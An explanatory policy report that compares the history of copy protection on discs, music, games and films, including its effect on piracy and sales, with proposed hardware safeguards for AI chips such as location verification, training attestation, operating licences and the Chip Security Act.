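The Librarian also refused an exemption for research on whether generative AI systems produce biased, sexually explicit or infringing material. Researchers said that section 1201 discouraged them from bypassing safeguards such as account checks. A Commerce Department agency supported an exemption, although it thought the law did not apply to most of this work. The Register found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their online platforms. Even with an exemption, a company could still close a researcher's account.

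The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. In its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the U.S. Copyright Office said on 28 October 2026 that it had reviewed 43 renewal petitions and that the Register intended to recommend keeping every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. That exemption had met serious opposition, so its supporters must make their case again from scratch. Supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027 to reply.

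## Buyers' objections and the measured effect on copying and sales

Few people who buy discs or songs petition the Copyright Office. Thousands wrote to the FCC to oppose the broadcast flag, and critics warned the public about Palladium, but buyers put more direct pressure on sellers by refusing to buy products, suing, or openly breaking the rules in large numbers.

### Refusing to buy: Divx

Circuit City sold Divx as an alternative to renting films. A customer paid about $4.50 for a disc and could watch it for 48 hours after first playing it. Watching it after that cost a few dollars more, and the player reported the viewing over a telephone line. Salon's *End of the road for pay-per-view DVDs* (1999) reported that the discs needed a special player, so people who had already bought a DVD player could not use them.

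When Circuit City gave up on Divx in June 1999, it had invested more than $200 million and customers had about 200,000 players, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Circuit City Ends Costly Venture Into Divx Video Format*. Registered customers could watch their discs until 30 June 2001, after which the discs would permanently stop working, according to Sound & Vision's *Last Rites for Divx, Clear Sailing for Open DVD*.

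It is unclear whether Divx failed because buyers rejected it. In the closing announcement from Digital Video Express (1999), the company behind the format, chairman Richard Sharp said that most people buying a DVD player at Circuit City had chosen a model with Divx. But those models also played ordinary DVDs, so their sales don't show that anyone wanted the pay-per-view discs. Salon attributed the failure to a shortage of retailers and film studios. Other electronics chains had an obvious reason not to promote a format that a competitor owned. Still, buyers could easily do without Divx, because ordinary DVDs were sold alongside it and had no time limit.

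### Lawsuits and regulators: Sony BMG's CDs

Existing CD players could not read encrypted discs, so in 2005 Sony BMG tried to stop copying on computers instead. Its protected discs worked normally in a CD player. In a Windows PC, they installed software that limited how many copies the owner could make and blocked transfers to portable players other than those from Sony BMG and Microsoft. The discs' media player also monitored which artists people listened to and showed them advertising, according to the *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2007) from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law.

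Sony BMG used two copy-protection programs, XCP and MediaMax. XCP came with a rootkit, software that changes the operating system to hide certain files. It hid every file whose name began with a particular string of characters, so a virus writer could hide a virus by starting its file name with that string. Mark Russinovich, a Windows specialist, discovered the rootkit on his own computer and described it publicly on 31 October 2005. Sony BMG then offered a removal tool that let any web page run software on some computers. Halderman and Felten found in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* that flaws in the two programs exposed users to serious security and privacy risks and weakened the copy protection.

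Sony BMG made more than 12.6 million of these discs between January and November 2005, and Californians bought about 930,000 of them, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG*. TV Technology's *Sony BMG compensates consumers for introducing security risks* put total sales at about 7 million. Nobody has a reliable count of the computers affected. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, found traces of XCP's internet traffic on more than half a million name servers, the machines that look up internet addresses, but one server may handle requests for a single household or for thousands of people.

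Sony BMG recalled millions of discs and faced class actions and government investigations. It paid $750,000, including legal costs, to settle with California and $4.25 million to settle with 39 states, according to the reporter Dan Kaplan in *Sony BMG settles with FTC*. Under the FTC settlement, customers could exchange their discs and claim up to $150 for damage caused by trying to remove the software. Sony BMG also had to disclose restrictions clearly, get consent before installing anything, and pay retailers to return discs that created security problems.

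These sums were small for a major record company, and the settlements did not forbid copy protection on CDs. But the consent requirement made it much less useful, since anyone who intended to copy a disc could decline the software. By the time of the FTC settlement, Sony BMG said it was not releasing CDs that installed such software and had no plans to.

### Mass disobedience: the key on Digg

In 2007 the AACS licensing body pressed several websites to remove its leaked processing key, including Digg, where users submitted links and voted them onto the front page. On 1 May Digg began deleting posts that contained the key. Users reposted it faster than the staff could remove it, and by the evening posts containing it filled the front page. Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, announced that the site would stop deleting the posts and accept the consequences.

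The key was 32 characters long, so people could easily put it in a song or on a shirt. Most of those who reposted it probably had no use for it, because few households owned an HD DVD or Blu-ray drive. They were protesting a company's attempt to suppress a number and a website's decision to help, so the episode is poor evidence of how many people wanted to copy films.

Digg's users changed little about the discs, because the licensing body was already replacing the key. But they made it riskier to use legal threats to contain a leak, since the threats brought the key to the attention of people who would otherwise never have heard of it.

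### Retreat by sellers: music downloads

When Apple opened its online music store in 2003, the record companies insisted on copy protection. Customers could put a purchased song on their iPods, but moving it between computers was harder, and other companies' portable players could not play it. The record companies were selling the same songs on unprotected CDs, so the restrictions on downloads could do little to keep music off file-sharing networks.

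EMI, one of the four major record companies, gave up copy protection in April 2007. Some people thought the announcement was an April Fool's joke. Barney Wragg, who ran EMI's digital business, told Zhang that protection made music cumbersome to use and had never stopped flagrant piracy (*Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, 2014). The head of Warner Music publicly defended protection, and Wragg said the rest of the industry stopped inviting him to meetings.

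The other three companies began selling part of their catalogues unprotected on Amazon that autumn. By April 2009 they had also dropped protection at Apple, which had more than 80% of online music sales. They did this partly because customers complained, but also because Apple did not license its protection system to other shops. A record company that wanted a rival shop to sell songs for the iPod therefore had to offer them unprotected. Encryption on downloads had given a device maker power over the record companies, unlike DVD encryption, which had given the studios power over device makers.

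### Why DVD owners objected less

EFF complained that the studios treated it as illegal for DVD owners to copy a disc to an iPod, make a spare in case children scratched the original, or copy a film to get past advertisements that the player would not skip. But most people who fought DVD protection had unusual needs, such as playing films on Linux, watching imported discs or storing a collection on a server.

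| Product | When buyers noticed the restriction | Ability they lost | Effect on their equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVD | When they tried to copy a disc or play an import | Little, since Macrovision already spoiled copies of many tapes | None |
| Divx | At every viewing after the first 48 hours | Keeping and replaying a disc they had bought | Needed a special player and a telephone line |
| Sony BMG CDs | When they used the disc in a PC, or when the news broke | Copying a CD freely and moving it to any player | Hidden software and security holes |
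| Protected downloads | When they changed computers or brands of player | Playing their music on any device | Tied them to one brand |

Buyers seem to have objected most when copy protection took away something they could already do. Divx hid nothing and did no damage, but it took away an ability that every videotape owner had. HDCP prevented some early high-definition sets, which their owners had already paid for, from showing a full-quality picture. DVD buyers lost little, because a DVD did almost everything that a prerecorded tape did, with a better picture, and few people had been making good copies of tapes.

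Visibility matters mainly because buyers can't object to something they haven't noticed. The rootkit was invisible for months and caused no protest until Russinovich wrote about it. Once people knew, the secrecy made their reaction worse. Because the rootkit also damaged computers, regulators could treat it as a consumer protection matter without having to decide how much copying the law should allow.

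### One leaked copy for everyone

Buyers' protests say little about whether protection reduces copying. In 2002 four Microsoft engineers argued that in the long run it could not. One of them was Peter Biddle, who was working on Palladium at the time. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used the word "darknet" for all the ways in which people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. They started from three assumptions:

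1. Some of the people who receive any widely distributed work will have it in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link these people.

If all three hold, one unprotected copy can supply everyone, and the other buyers never have to defeat the protection themselves.

The assumption that someone will always obtain a usable copy has held up best. Suppose a film has 5 million buyers, acting independently, and only one person in a million is able and willing to extract it. The chance that none of them does so is

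(1 − 1/1,000,000)^5,000,000 ≈ 0.7%.

Even if better protection reduced this to one person in 7 million, a leak would still be about as likely as not. A lock in a disc player also can't stop a copy that leaks before anyone applies the protection. A DVD-quality copy of *The Expendables 3* appeared online three weeks before the film reached American cinemas, and people downloaded it 189,000 times within 24 hours, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *The Expendables 3 Leak and the Financial Impact of Pre-Release Piracy*. However, Biddle and colleagues limited the assumption to mass-market works and excluded military, industrial and personal secrets, which far fewer people hold.

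People's willingness to copy is less constant. Most users of Gnutella, a file-sharing network, downloaded files without offering any, so a small fraction of the computers supplied most of the material. Copyright owners could find those computers and threaten the people who ran them. The engineers acknowledged that such threats seemed to be working, but expected people to switch to sharing in smaller groups of friends, which would be much harder to detect.

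In 2002, most homes still lacked fast connections. A film compressed to 700 megabytes took about 28 hours to download over a 56-kilobit modem. At 100 megabits a second, a common speed today, it takes less than a minute. Biddle and colleagues wrote that people had to be very determined to download a film when they could rent one for a few dollars.

The paper therefore contained the main reply to its argument. Even sophisticated protection is useless if copies reach everyone instantly, but weak protection is "highly effective" if people share only within isolated groups, because someone in each group has to break it separately. Between these extremes, protection can be worth paying for if it delays the first good copy or makes the copy unpleasant to find and use. The value of the delay depends on how quickly people lose interest in buying the work.

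Biddle and colleagues also thought a seller would probably earn more by selling songs without copy protection, because a protected song costs money and does less than a pirated one.

### Music sales without protection

The economist Laurina Zhang tested something close to this using the two years between EMI's decision to drop copy protection and the other companies' decisions to do the same. Most of the other companies' albums were still protected during that time, so Zhang could use their sales to estimate what EMI's would have been without the change. She collected monthly American sales for 5,864 albums by 634 artists, all released before 2007, and adjusted for differences between albums and for events that affected the whole market.

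On this adjusted measure, online sales of EMI albums were about 22% ahead of the others before the change and about 32% ahead afterwards. Zhang's main estimate is that removing protection raised online sales by 10%, which matches what Wragg remembered from EMI.

Less popular albums accounted for the gain. Sales rose about 30% for albums that had sold fewer than 25,000 copies in their first three years, and 24% for those below 100,000. For albums above a million copies, the estimate was slightly negative and very uncertain, ranging from a 32% fall to a 23% rise. Zhang concluded that unprotected files made it easier for people to discover obscure music through friends.

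People may instead have bought more because the files had become more useful. Apple also sold EMI's unprotected songs at higher sound quality, and initially at a higher price. To separate these explanations, Zhang looked at older albums that EMI's artists had released with other companies. Those albums were still protected, yet the less popular ones also sold better after EMI's change. This supports the discovery explanation, although it doesn't rule out some benefit from better files.

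The study supports Biddle and colleagues' prediction for most of a record company's catalogue, but leaves the question open for hits, which earn most of the money. It also measured sales but not piracy, and Zhang noted that copying might have grown even more than sales did. Its main limitation as evidence about hardware protection is that these songs were already available unprotected on CD, so the restriction EMI dropped was inconveniencing customers while keeping almost nothing from pirates. A studio whose discs are still secure would give up much more protection by dropping its restrictions.

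### Games and the value of a few weeks

PC games provide better evidence on the effect of delay. Many game companies protect them with Denuvo, software that makes it hard to alter a game to run without a purchase. Hackers crack some of these games within days and others only after months. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, compared the revenue of games that had been cracked with that of games that had not, using 86 Denuvo games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

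A game cracked in its first week lost about 20% of its revenue, while one cracked after six weeks lost about 5%, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* reported that the average loss was close to zero after twelve weeks. Volckmann therefore saw little reason to keep Denuvo's copy protection on a game for more than three months, especially since many players dislike it and it can have technical side effects.

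These figures give a rough value for *L* in Princeton CITP's model, the number of days that sets how quickly the value of protection fades. A fall from 20% to 5% in about five and a half weeks implies an *L* of about four weeks. If cracks came at random after twelve weeks on average, protection would preserve 12 ÷ (12 + 4), or three-quarters, of the revenue that a game would lose to an immediate crack. That is about 15% of the game's total revenue, so protection can be useful even if it eventually fails.

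Volckmann had no direct sales data and estimated sales from user reviews and player counts. Comparing cracked and uncracked games could also mislead if hackers chose the most promising titles first. But according to heise online's *Games*, neither price nor user ratings predicted how quickly a game was cracked, which makes that bias less likely. Every game in the study used Denuvo, so the results can't show how many sales were lost because of the protection itself. Denuvo also isn't built into hardware. A publisher can get a new version for each game, whereas a disc format has to keep working with players sold years earlier.

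The delay may also be getting shorter. In late 2025 hackers released a general bypass that runs deep inside Windows and answers Denuvo's security checks itself, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). Some players still wait for cracks of individual games because they don't want to give a stranger's software that much control over their computers. Inconvenience can therefore protect sales even after hackers have defeated the copy protection. In September 2026 Denuvo sued the unidentified hacker known as voices38 in California over cracks for at least 26 games. The hacker replied that everything would continue as normal, and has released more cracks since Denuvo compiled its list.

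### Conflicting results for films

The evidence on films is less consistent. According to a Jotwell review of their paper, Klaus Ackermann, Wendy Bradley and Jack Francis Cameron recorded when the first high-quality pirated copy of each American release appeared on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, between January 2004 and January 2020. They compared those dates with box-office takings. After such a copy appeared, weekly takings fell by 26.6% for films that depend mainly on story and rose by 24.4% for spectacle films, according to TorrentFreak's *Online Piracy Can Boost Box Office Revenue, Study Suggests*.

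The researchers' explanation is that a pirated copy advertises a spectacle film without replacing the experience of seeing it on a big screen, whereas a drama is much the same at home. Bradley suggested in SMU's *Spectacular* (2024) that studios could relax enforcement for spectacle films and protect story films more strictly.

Earlier studies disagreed even about the average effect. One found that piracy before a film's release reduced box-office revenue by 19% compared with piracy that began after release. The economist Koleman Strumpf estimated the overall loss from file sharing at about 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, and found that leaks shortly before the premiere slightly increased revenue, according to TorrentFreak's *File-Sharing Doesn’t Hurt Box Office Revenue, Research Finds*. Strumpf estimated how each leak changed a film's projected revenue, while most earlier work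 had compared early leaks with late ones.

All of these studies measured cinema takings, whereas disc encryption protects home video. Discs usually come out later and compete much more directly with pirated files, because both offer the same film on the same television. Higher ticket sales for a spectacle film therefore don't imply higher disc sales. The results for story films are probably a better guide to home video, though this is an inference from cinema data.

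### DVD sales after DeCSS

Few households owned a DVD player when DeCSS appeared in 1999, and almost all of the format's growth came afterwards. Biddle and colleagues wrote in 2002 that protected DVDs had succeeded beyond the industry's wildest expectations. EFF, which put disc sales in the billions, called the protection a "total failure" against piracy and argued that the studios kept it to control what players could do.

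DVD's success is strong evidence that a format can make a great deal of money after its encryption fails. It is much weaker evidence that the encryption was unnecessary, because nobody can observe how many discs the studios would have sold with a secure system or with none. For the first several years, slow internet connections provided much of the protection against copying. The law also kept convenient copying programs out of large American shops, so for most people the practical choice was still between buying a disc and renting one.

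The major studios had agreed to support DVD because it was encrypted, so the encryption had also served part of its purpose before anyone broke it. They kept releasing films on DVD after the break, which suggests that their DVD income comfortably exceeded their losses from copying. But they demanded much stronger encryption for Blu-ray, perhaps because they thought the break had been costly. EFF's explanation, that encryption gave them control over players, would account for the demand equally well.

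## Safeguards proposed for AI chips

AI chips are the processors that train and run large AI models, and Nvidia sells most of the advanced ones. The United States restricts their export to China, but smugglers get them there anyway. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted this to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). TechSpot reported that when lawmakers first proposed tracking the chips, the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls had no information about where they were.

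Hardware-enabled mechanisms could supply that information. These are functions in or around a chip that verify or enforce a rule about where or how people use it. Some proposed mechanisms would only check a chip's location, while others could stop the chip from working.

### Timing a chip's replies

Location verification is the least intrusive proposal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply took. As in the timing test for flagged broadcasts, the signature stops another computer from answering in the chip's place, and a fast reply limits how far away the chip can be.

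Suppose a server in Singapore receives the reply after 10 milliseconds. If the signal travelled through optical fibre, at about 200,000 km per second, the chip is at most

200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

from the server. A radio link would raise the limit to 1,500 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and the mainland is farther. As long as nobody has extracted the key, the reply therefore proves that the chip is in neither place. It does not prove that the chip is in Singapore, since parts of Malaysia and Indonesia are also within 1,000 km. But if the only question is whether the chip has reached mainland China, the test has answered it.

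The same reply to a server in Seoul would prove much less, because the Chinese port of Dalian is only about 500 km away. The method works best with many servers close to where the chips are supposed to be. Network congestion weakens it. A chip in Singapore on a busy network might take 30 milliseconds to reply, which would show only that it is within 3,000 km of the server, a range that includes much of southern China.

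Tim Fist, a former engineer cited by TechSpot, expected the method to identify the country a chip is in. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated that it would be accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Accuracy of 20 miles allows almost no extra delay, since light travels that distance through fibre and back in about a third of a millisecond.

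The chip holds the secret key, and its maker certifies the matching public key. The results go to whoever runs the servers, which could be the maker, a cloud company or a government. A chip that fails the test keeps working, and someone has to find out why it failed.

This is also the most mature of the proposals. A small team built a working version for Nvidia's H100 chip in a few weeks with readily available software, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*. Because the team needed no new hardware, the foundation expected the method to work on chips already exported.

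Nvidia announced its own system, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips. It uses reply times and other data from the servers to assess whether chips are at their authorised locations, and by the end of November 2026 it covered more than 100,000 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The deployment is small compared with the millions of data-centre chips Nvidia sells, and it provides little evidence of how well the system would work against a smuggler, who has every reason to remove the software or feed it false data.

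### Signed reports on what a chip computes

A chip can be in an approved location and still do work that a government wants to prevent. An outside party can detect this only with evidence about the computation itself.

Part of the technology is already on sale. Each Nvidia H100 has its own secret key, and Nvidia certifies the matching public key. The chip can use its secret key to sign an attestation of its firmware and settings, much as a TPM does for a personal computer. Cloud customers use the attestation to check that they are sending private data to a genuine, correctly configured chip. But it doesn't cover what the customer then runs on the chip.

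Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed in 2023 to extend such records to the training of AI models. From time to time, the chip would log a hash of the model held in its memory. The company training the model would keep its training data and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would later take the logs from a sample of chips, rerun short stretches of the reported training and check the results against the hashes. If the company had secretly trained a different model, the results would not match.

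The inspector would not need to examine every chip. If a secret training run used a fraction *f* of all chips, and the inspector picked *n* of them at random, the chance of missing the run completely would be

(1 − *f*)^*n*.

If a run uses 1% of the chips and the inspector samples 300 at random, the chance that the sample includes none of the chips used is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The calculation assumes that the inspector knows where all the chips are, so location verification or a good inventory has to come first. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the logs.

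A missing or unexplained log would lead to an inspection or a penalty, and the chip would keep running in the meantime. The scheme is much less mature than location verification. Chips can already sign statements about their firmware, but getting them to report reliably on training is still a research problem.

### Licences that run out

An operating licence goes further because the chip stops, or slows down drastically, when the licence expires. In a typical design, the process has four steps:

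1. The chip produces a random number and sends it to the licensing body.
2. The licensing body signs that number together with an allowance, such as 1,000 hours of operation.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key stored inside it, and starts counting down.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new licence with a new random number, so nobody can reuse the old one.

The chip does not have to be online for this, since an operator could carry the messages in and out on a memory stick. A smuggled chip would work only until its allowance ran out, because the licensing body would refuse to renew it.

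The licensing body's signing key is the most important secret in this scheme, because anyone who stole it could license every smuggled chip. The licensing body could also shut down data centres that had broken no rule if it withheld renewals because of a mistake, a cyberattack or a political decision. People who object to "kill switches" in chips are worried about this power.

Intel has sold server processors with extra features that a paid licence switches on, so the basic function already exists. Making it withstand an owner with physical access and a lot of money at stake is harder. Before anyone had introduced a bill, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who has designed chips, originally wanted American rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. In November 2026 he said he would propose operating licences in the new year, with a check before a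 chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

### A second processor that enforces the rules

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple set out in 2025. It puts a guarantee processor next to the AI chip and seals both in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The guarantee processor monitors the data and instructions going in and out of the chip, and can block work that breaks a rule.

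The rules are programmable. One might cap the computation in a single training run, and another might stop operators from running a model that has not passed certain safety tests. The processor could also restrict fast connections to other chips. Training a very large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so this would prevent large runs without affecting smaller jobs.

Whoever can sign new rules controls what the chips will do. The design allows for several signatories, such as governments, all of whom would have to approve a change. It also calls for hardware and software that outsiders can inspect, so that a country buying the chips could check that they contained no hidden functions. If somebody opened the enclosure, the processor would erase its keys or disable the chip.

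FlexHEG is the least mature proposal and remains a research project in 2026. Its designers suggested starting with sealed enclosures around existing chips, which would be quicker than designing new chips. But engineers would still have to show that the enclosure can resist tampering by a well-funded state, and that the guarantee processor can detect forbidden work when the owner tries to disguise it.

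### What the Chip Security Act requires

Chip tracking is the only proposed safeguard that has come close to becoming American law. The Chip Security Act covers advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The May 2025 text identified them by their export-control categories, chiefly 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* analysed a draft that excluded consumer hardware and small devices that run AI outside data centres.

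The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Each covered chip must have a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether anyone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern". Despite its name, the mechanism does not have to be in the chip. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the listed examples include periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. The other options reportedly include timed replies and attestations by the company. These attestations are the company's own declarations and are much weaker evidence than a statement signed by the chip.

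The Commerce Department needs to choose only one of these options. It must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, which in practice rules out anything like FlexHEG at first.

Audits work even in data centres that have no outside connection. Rehman, who has no legal training, pointed out that the word "periodic" does not require surprise visits, so a company could move the evidence before the auditors arrived. Nvidia's experience with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, shows both the use and the limits of inspections. Huang told senators that when Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's data centres, the customer seemed reluctant to show some of the equipment. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the customer's apparent reluctance doesn't establish where any chip went.

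The committee gave Commerce much more time than the original bill had:

| Duty | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism for exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Issue the rule on reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Finish an assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
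| Require stronger mechanisms that the assessment supports | Compulsory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

If the March version became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman assumed that pressure from the chip industry had lengthened the deadlines.

The duty to report to Commerce applies whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. It also covers evidence of tampering or attempted tampering. A timed reply that is too slow to rule out that the chip is in China could therefore require a report even if the chip has never moved. Commerce would have to write its rule carefully, or its staff could spend their time on reports caused by network faults.

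CSIS reported that the draft it examined avoided language suggesting mandatory kill switches. The draft would have prohibited any feature that could weaken cybersecurity or "disable functionality without due process", wording that would seem to permit a shutdown that followed a proper procedure. It left more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, to a later study.

### Location without limits on use

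These requirements do not limit what a lawfully placed chip may compute. A company could train a dangerous model on 100,000 chips in an approved data centre, and every chip would pass the location check. The Act does not cover chips that stay in the United States.

The same gap exists for remote access. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet while the chips are still at the location listed in their export papers. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a companion bill, the AI Overwatch Act, addresses this kind of renting. It would rely on export rules, with no check inside the chip.

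Tracking could still be a first step towards limits on use, since inspectors can't verify what chips are doing without knowing where they are. The bill makes it optional for Commerce to keep a register of exported chips and their users. Rehman wanted the register to be compulsory because its records could later help to verify an international treaty on AI.

### Supporters and opponents

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill in the Senate in May 2025. Eight House members from both parties, including Foster, followed on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, also supports it.

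Supporters outside Congress want the bill for different reasons. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, presented location checks as a practical way to find out where strategically important chips go. AI safety groups also want to know where the chips go, and some hope to build on the checks later. Companies that sell chip-tracking technology, such as the start-up Lucid Computing, would gain customers.

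The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The association, the technology lobby TechNet and other industry bodies also wrote to the House committee to ask for a full review of feasibility and standards before any legislation, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, called this a catch-22 because the trade groups wanted proof that the technology worked at global scale but opposed the deployment that could provide it.

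The industry's objection that these checks are untested was already hard to defend when a small team had a working version on the H100, and Fleet Intelligence has made it harder. The industry has a better case on reliability, because nobody has published evidence of how often the checks would raise false alarms across millions of chips or how well they resist determined smugglers. But Commerce could require audits until it trusted the software, which weakens even that objection.

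### Nvidia's public and private positions

In May 2025 Huang told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Nvidia also warned that tracking could become a back door into its products. Transformer noted that timed replies need no back door and that the bill doesn't require one. It thought Nvidia's real worry was that overseas customers would stop trusting its chips and buy from another company. That worry is reasonable even if tracking wouldn't create a back door, since customers might avoid the chips if they believed it did.

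Foster said Nvidia's attitude was different in private. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had answered his technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Foster co-sponsored the bill, so he is not a neutral source, but his account fits what the company did next.

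On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The company gave no start date. Three days later, Huang cited the tool in the Senate as a way to detect and prevent smuggling.

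Nvidia has therefore accepted tracking as a condition of some sales, which undercuts the claim that tracking can't be done. A condition of sale is still weaker than a mandate, because Nvidia can decide which customers it applies to and can drop it later, and it doesn't bind other chipmakers. The change also came when Nvidia had less to lose in China. The company had stopped selling its licensed H200 chips there and had told investors to expect no Chinese revenue, Faisal reported, although less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion in the latest quarter.

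### China's objections

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged tracking and remote-shutdown functions in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions. The Chinese government had an interest in discouraging a measure against chip smuggling into China. It also had the same reason as any other buyer to distrust a chip that a foreign government might be able to switch off.

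By July 2026, Congress was preparing to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of those two would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and the second would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips there for at least 18 months. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026), though the Chip Security Act's location checks probably concerned it less than the restrictions on sales.

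### Where the bill stood on 5 December 2026

On 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. The House had approved its own version of the defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), and leaders of both chambers had since agreed to include the three chip bills in the final package. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang.

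Negotiators had not released the final text when Faisal reported the agreement on 4 December, so its deadlines and its clause on disabling chips could differ from those in the earlier versions. Both chambers then had to pass the package, and the president had to sign it.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so adding a controversial measure to it is one of the safest ways to get that measure passed. But in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to keep another chip-export measure, the Gain AI Act, out of that year's bill. Opponents were still trying to keep such measures out in November 2026, when Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, asked for a "clean" defence bill that would not harm the AI chip industry (Tiahrt 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*).

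## What each copy-protection case suggests for AI chips

The Chip Security Act would make companies add a safeguard that their buyers did not ask for, much as the studios wanted makers of players and recorders to do. Rohlf (2024) examined proposals for chips that check a licence before working and report how people use them, and wrote that this approach was "conceptually very similar in its design, enforcement mechanisms, and implementation" to digital rights management. Vipra, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, classed such controls as technological protection measures, a term that also covers copy protection, but added that nobody openly proposes them mainly to protect intellectual property.

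Most other writers on chip safeguards don't discuss copy protection, though some reach conclusions that the cases support. The inferences below rest on the cases alone unless a named writer makes the argument.

### Exports in place of films

Makers of DVD players accepted the studios' rules to get the keys their players needed to show Hollywood films. Chipmakers might likewise be willing to build in a safeguard if that were the only way to get something they badly wanted, such as a government's permission to export.

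*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, proposed a bargain of this kind. The proposal was modeled on a scheme for encouraging vaccine development, in which a government guarantees a market in advance. The Commerce Department would promise chip companies future access to foreign markets if they built in a specified set of security features. For example, it could promise to approve more sales to low-risk customers in China, or not to extend export controls to more countries. The companies would pay for the research because export restrictions already cost them so much revenue.

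The Center for AI Safety Action Fund similarly argues that without location verification, the Commerce Department has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and looser ones, which let smugglers operate. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious about the prospect of loosening controls. It says governments might need extremely high confidence in a mechanism before rolling back existing controls, and that using one to avoid extending controls to more countries seems more feasible.

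Export permission can work as the DVD licence did only if it is worth more than the cost of compliance and it lasts. A licensed player went on playing DVDs for as long as the machine worked, but a government can withdraw an export permission after a company has redesigned its chips. If a company had acted in January 2024 on CNAS's suggestion about low-risk Chinese customers, by December 2026 it would have faced a Congress that was close to banning sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. The American government still allowed sales of the older H200 case by case, Faisal reported. Access to other countries looks like a safer reward, since the American government wants its companies' chips to dominate there.

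Requiring export permission also gives a government no control over chips that aren't exported. The European Union could apply pressure another way, by requiring AI systems that operate in its economy to run on chips with built-in verification. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting article, puts the chance of some such requirement before 2029 at about 25%. This would be closer to the DVD case, because AI companies want European customers and would ask chipmakers for approved chips. But a company could serve those customers using approved chips and train its models on other chips elsewhere, so the rule would have to cover training too.

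Region control suggests that safeguards in AI chips might also be used to serve commercial interests. O'Gara and colleagues pointed out that chipmakers might want monitoring for their own reasons. Some customers connect large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips to train AI, which breaks the company's terms of service and may be cheaper than buying data-centre chips. Monitoring would help Nvidia keep the two markets separate, much as region control helped studios separate markets by region. This gives manufacturers a reason to cooperate, but buyers may suspect that the "security" features are meant to keep prices high.

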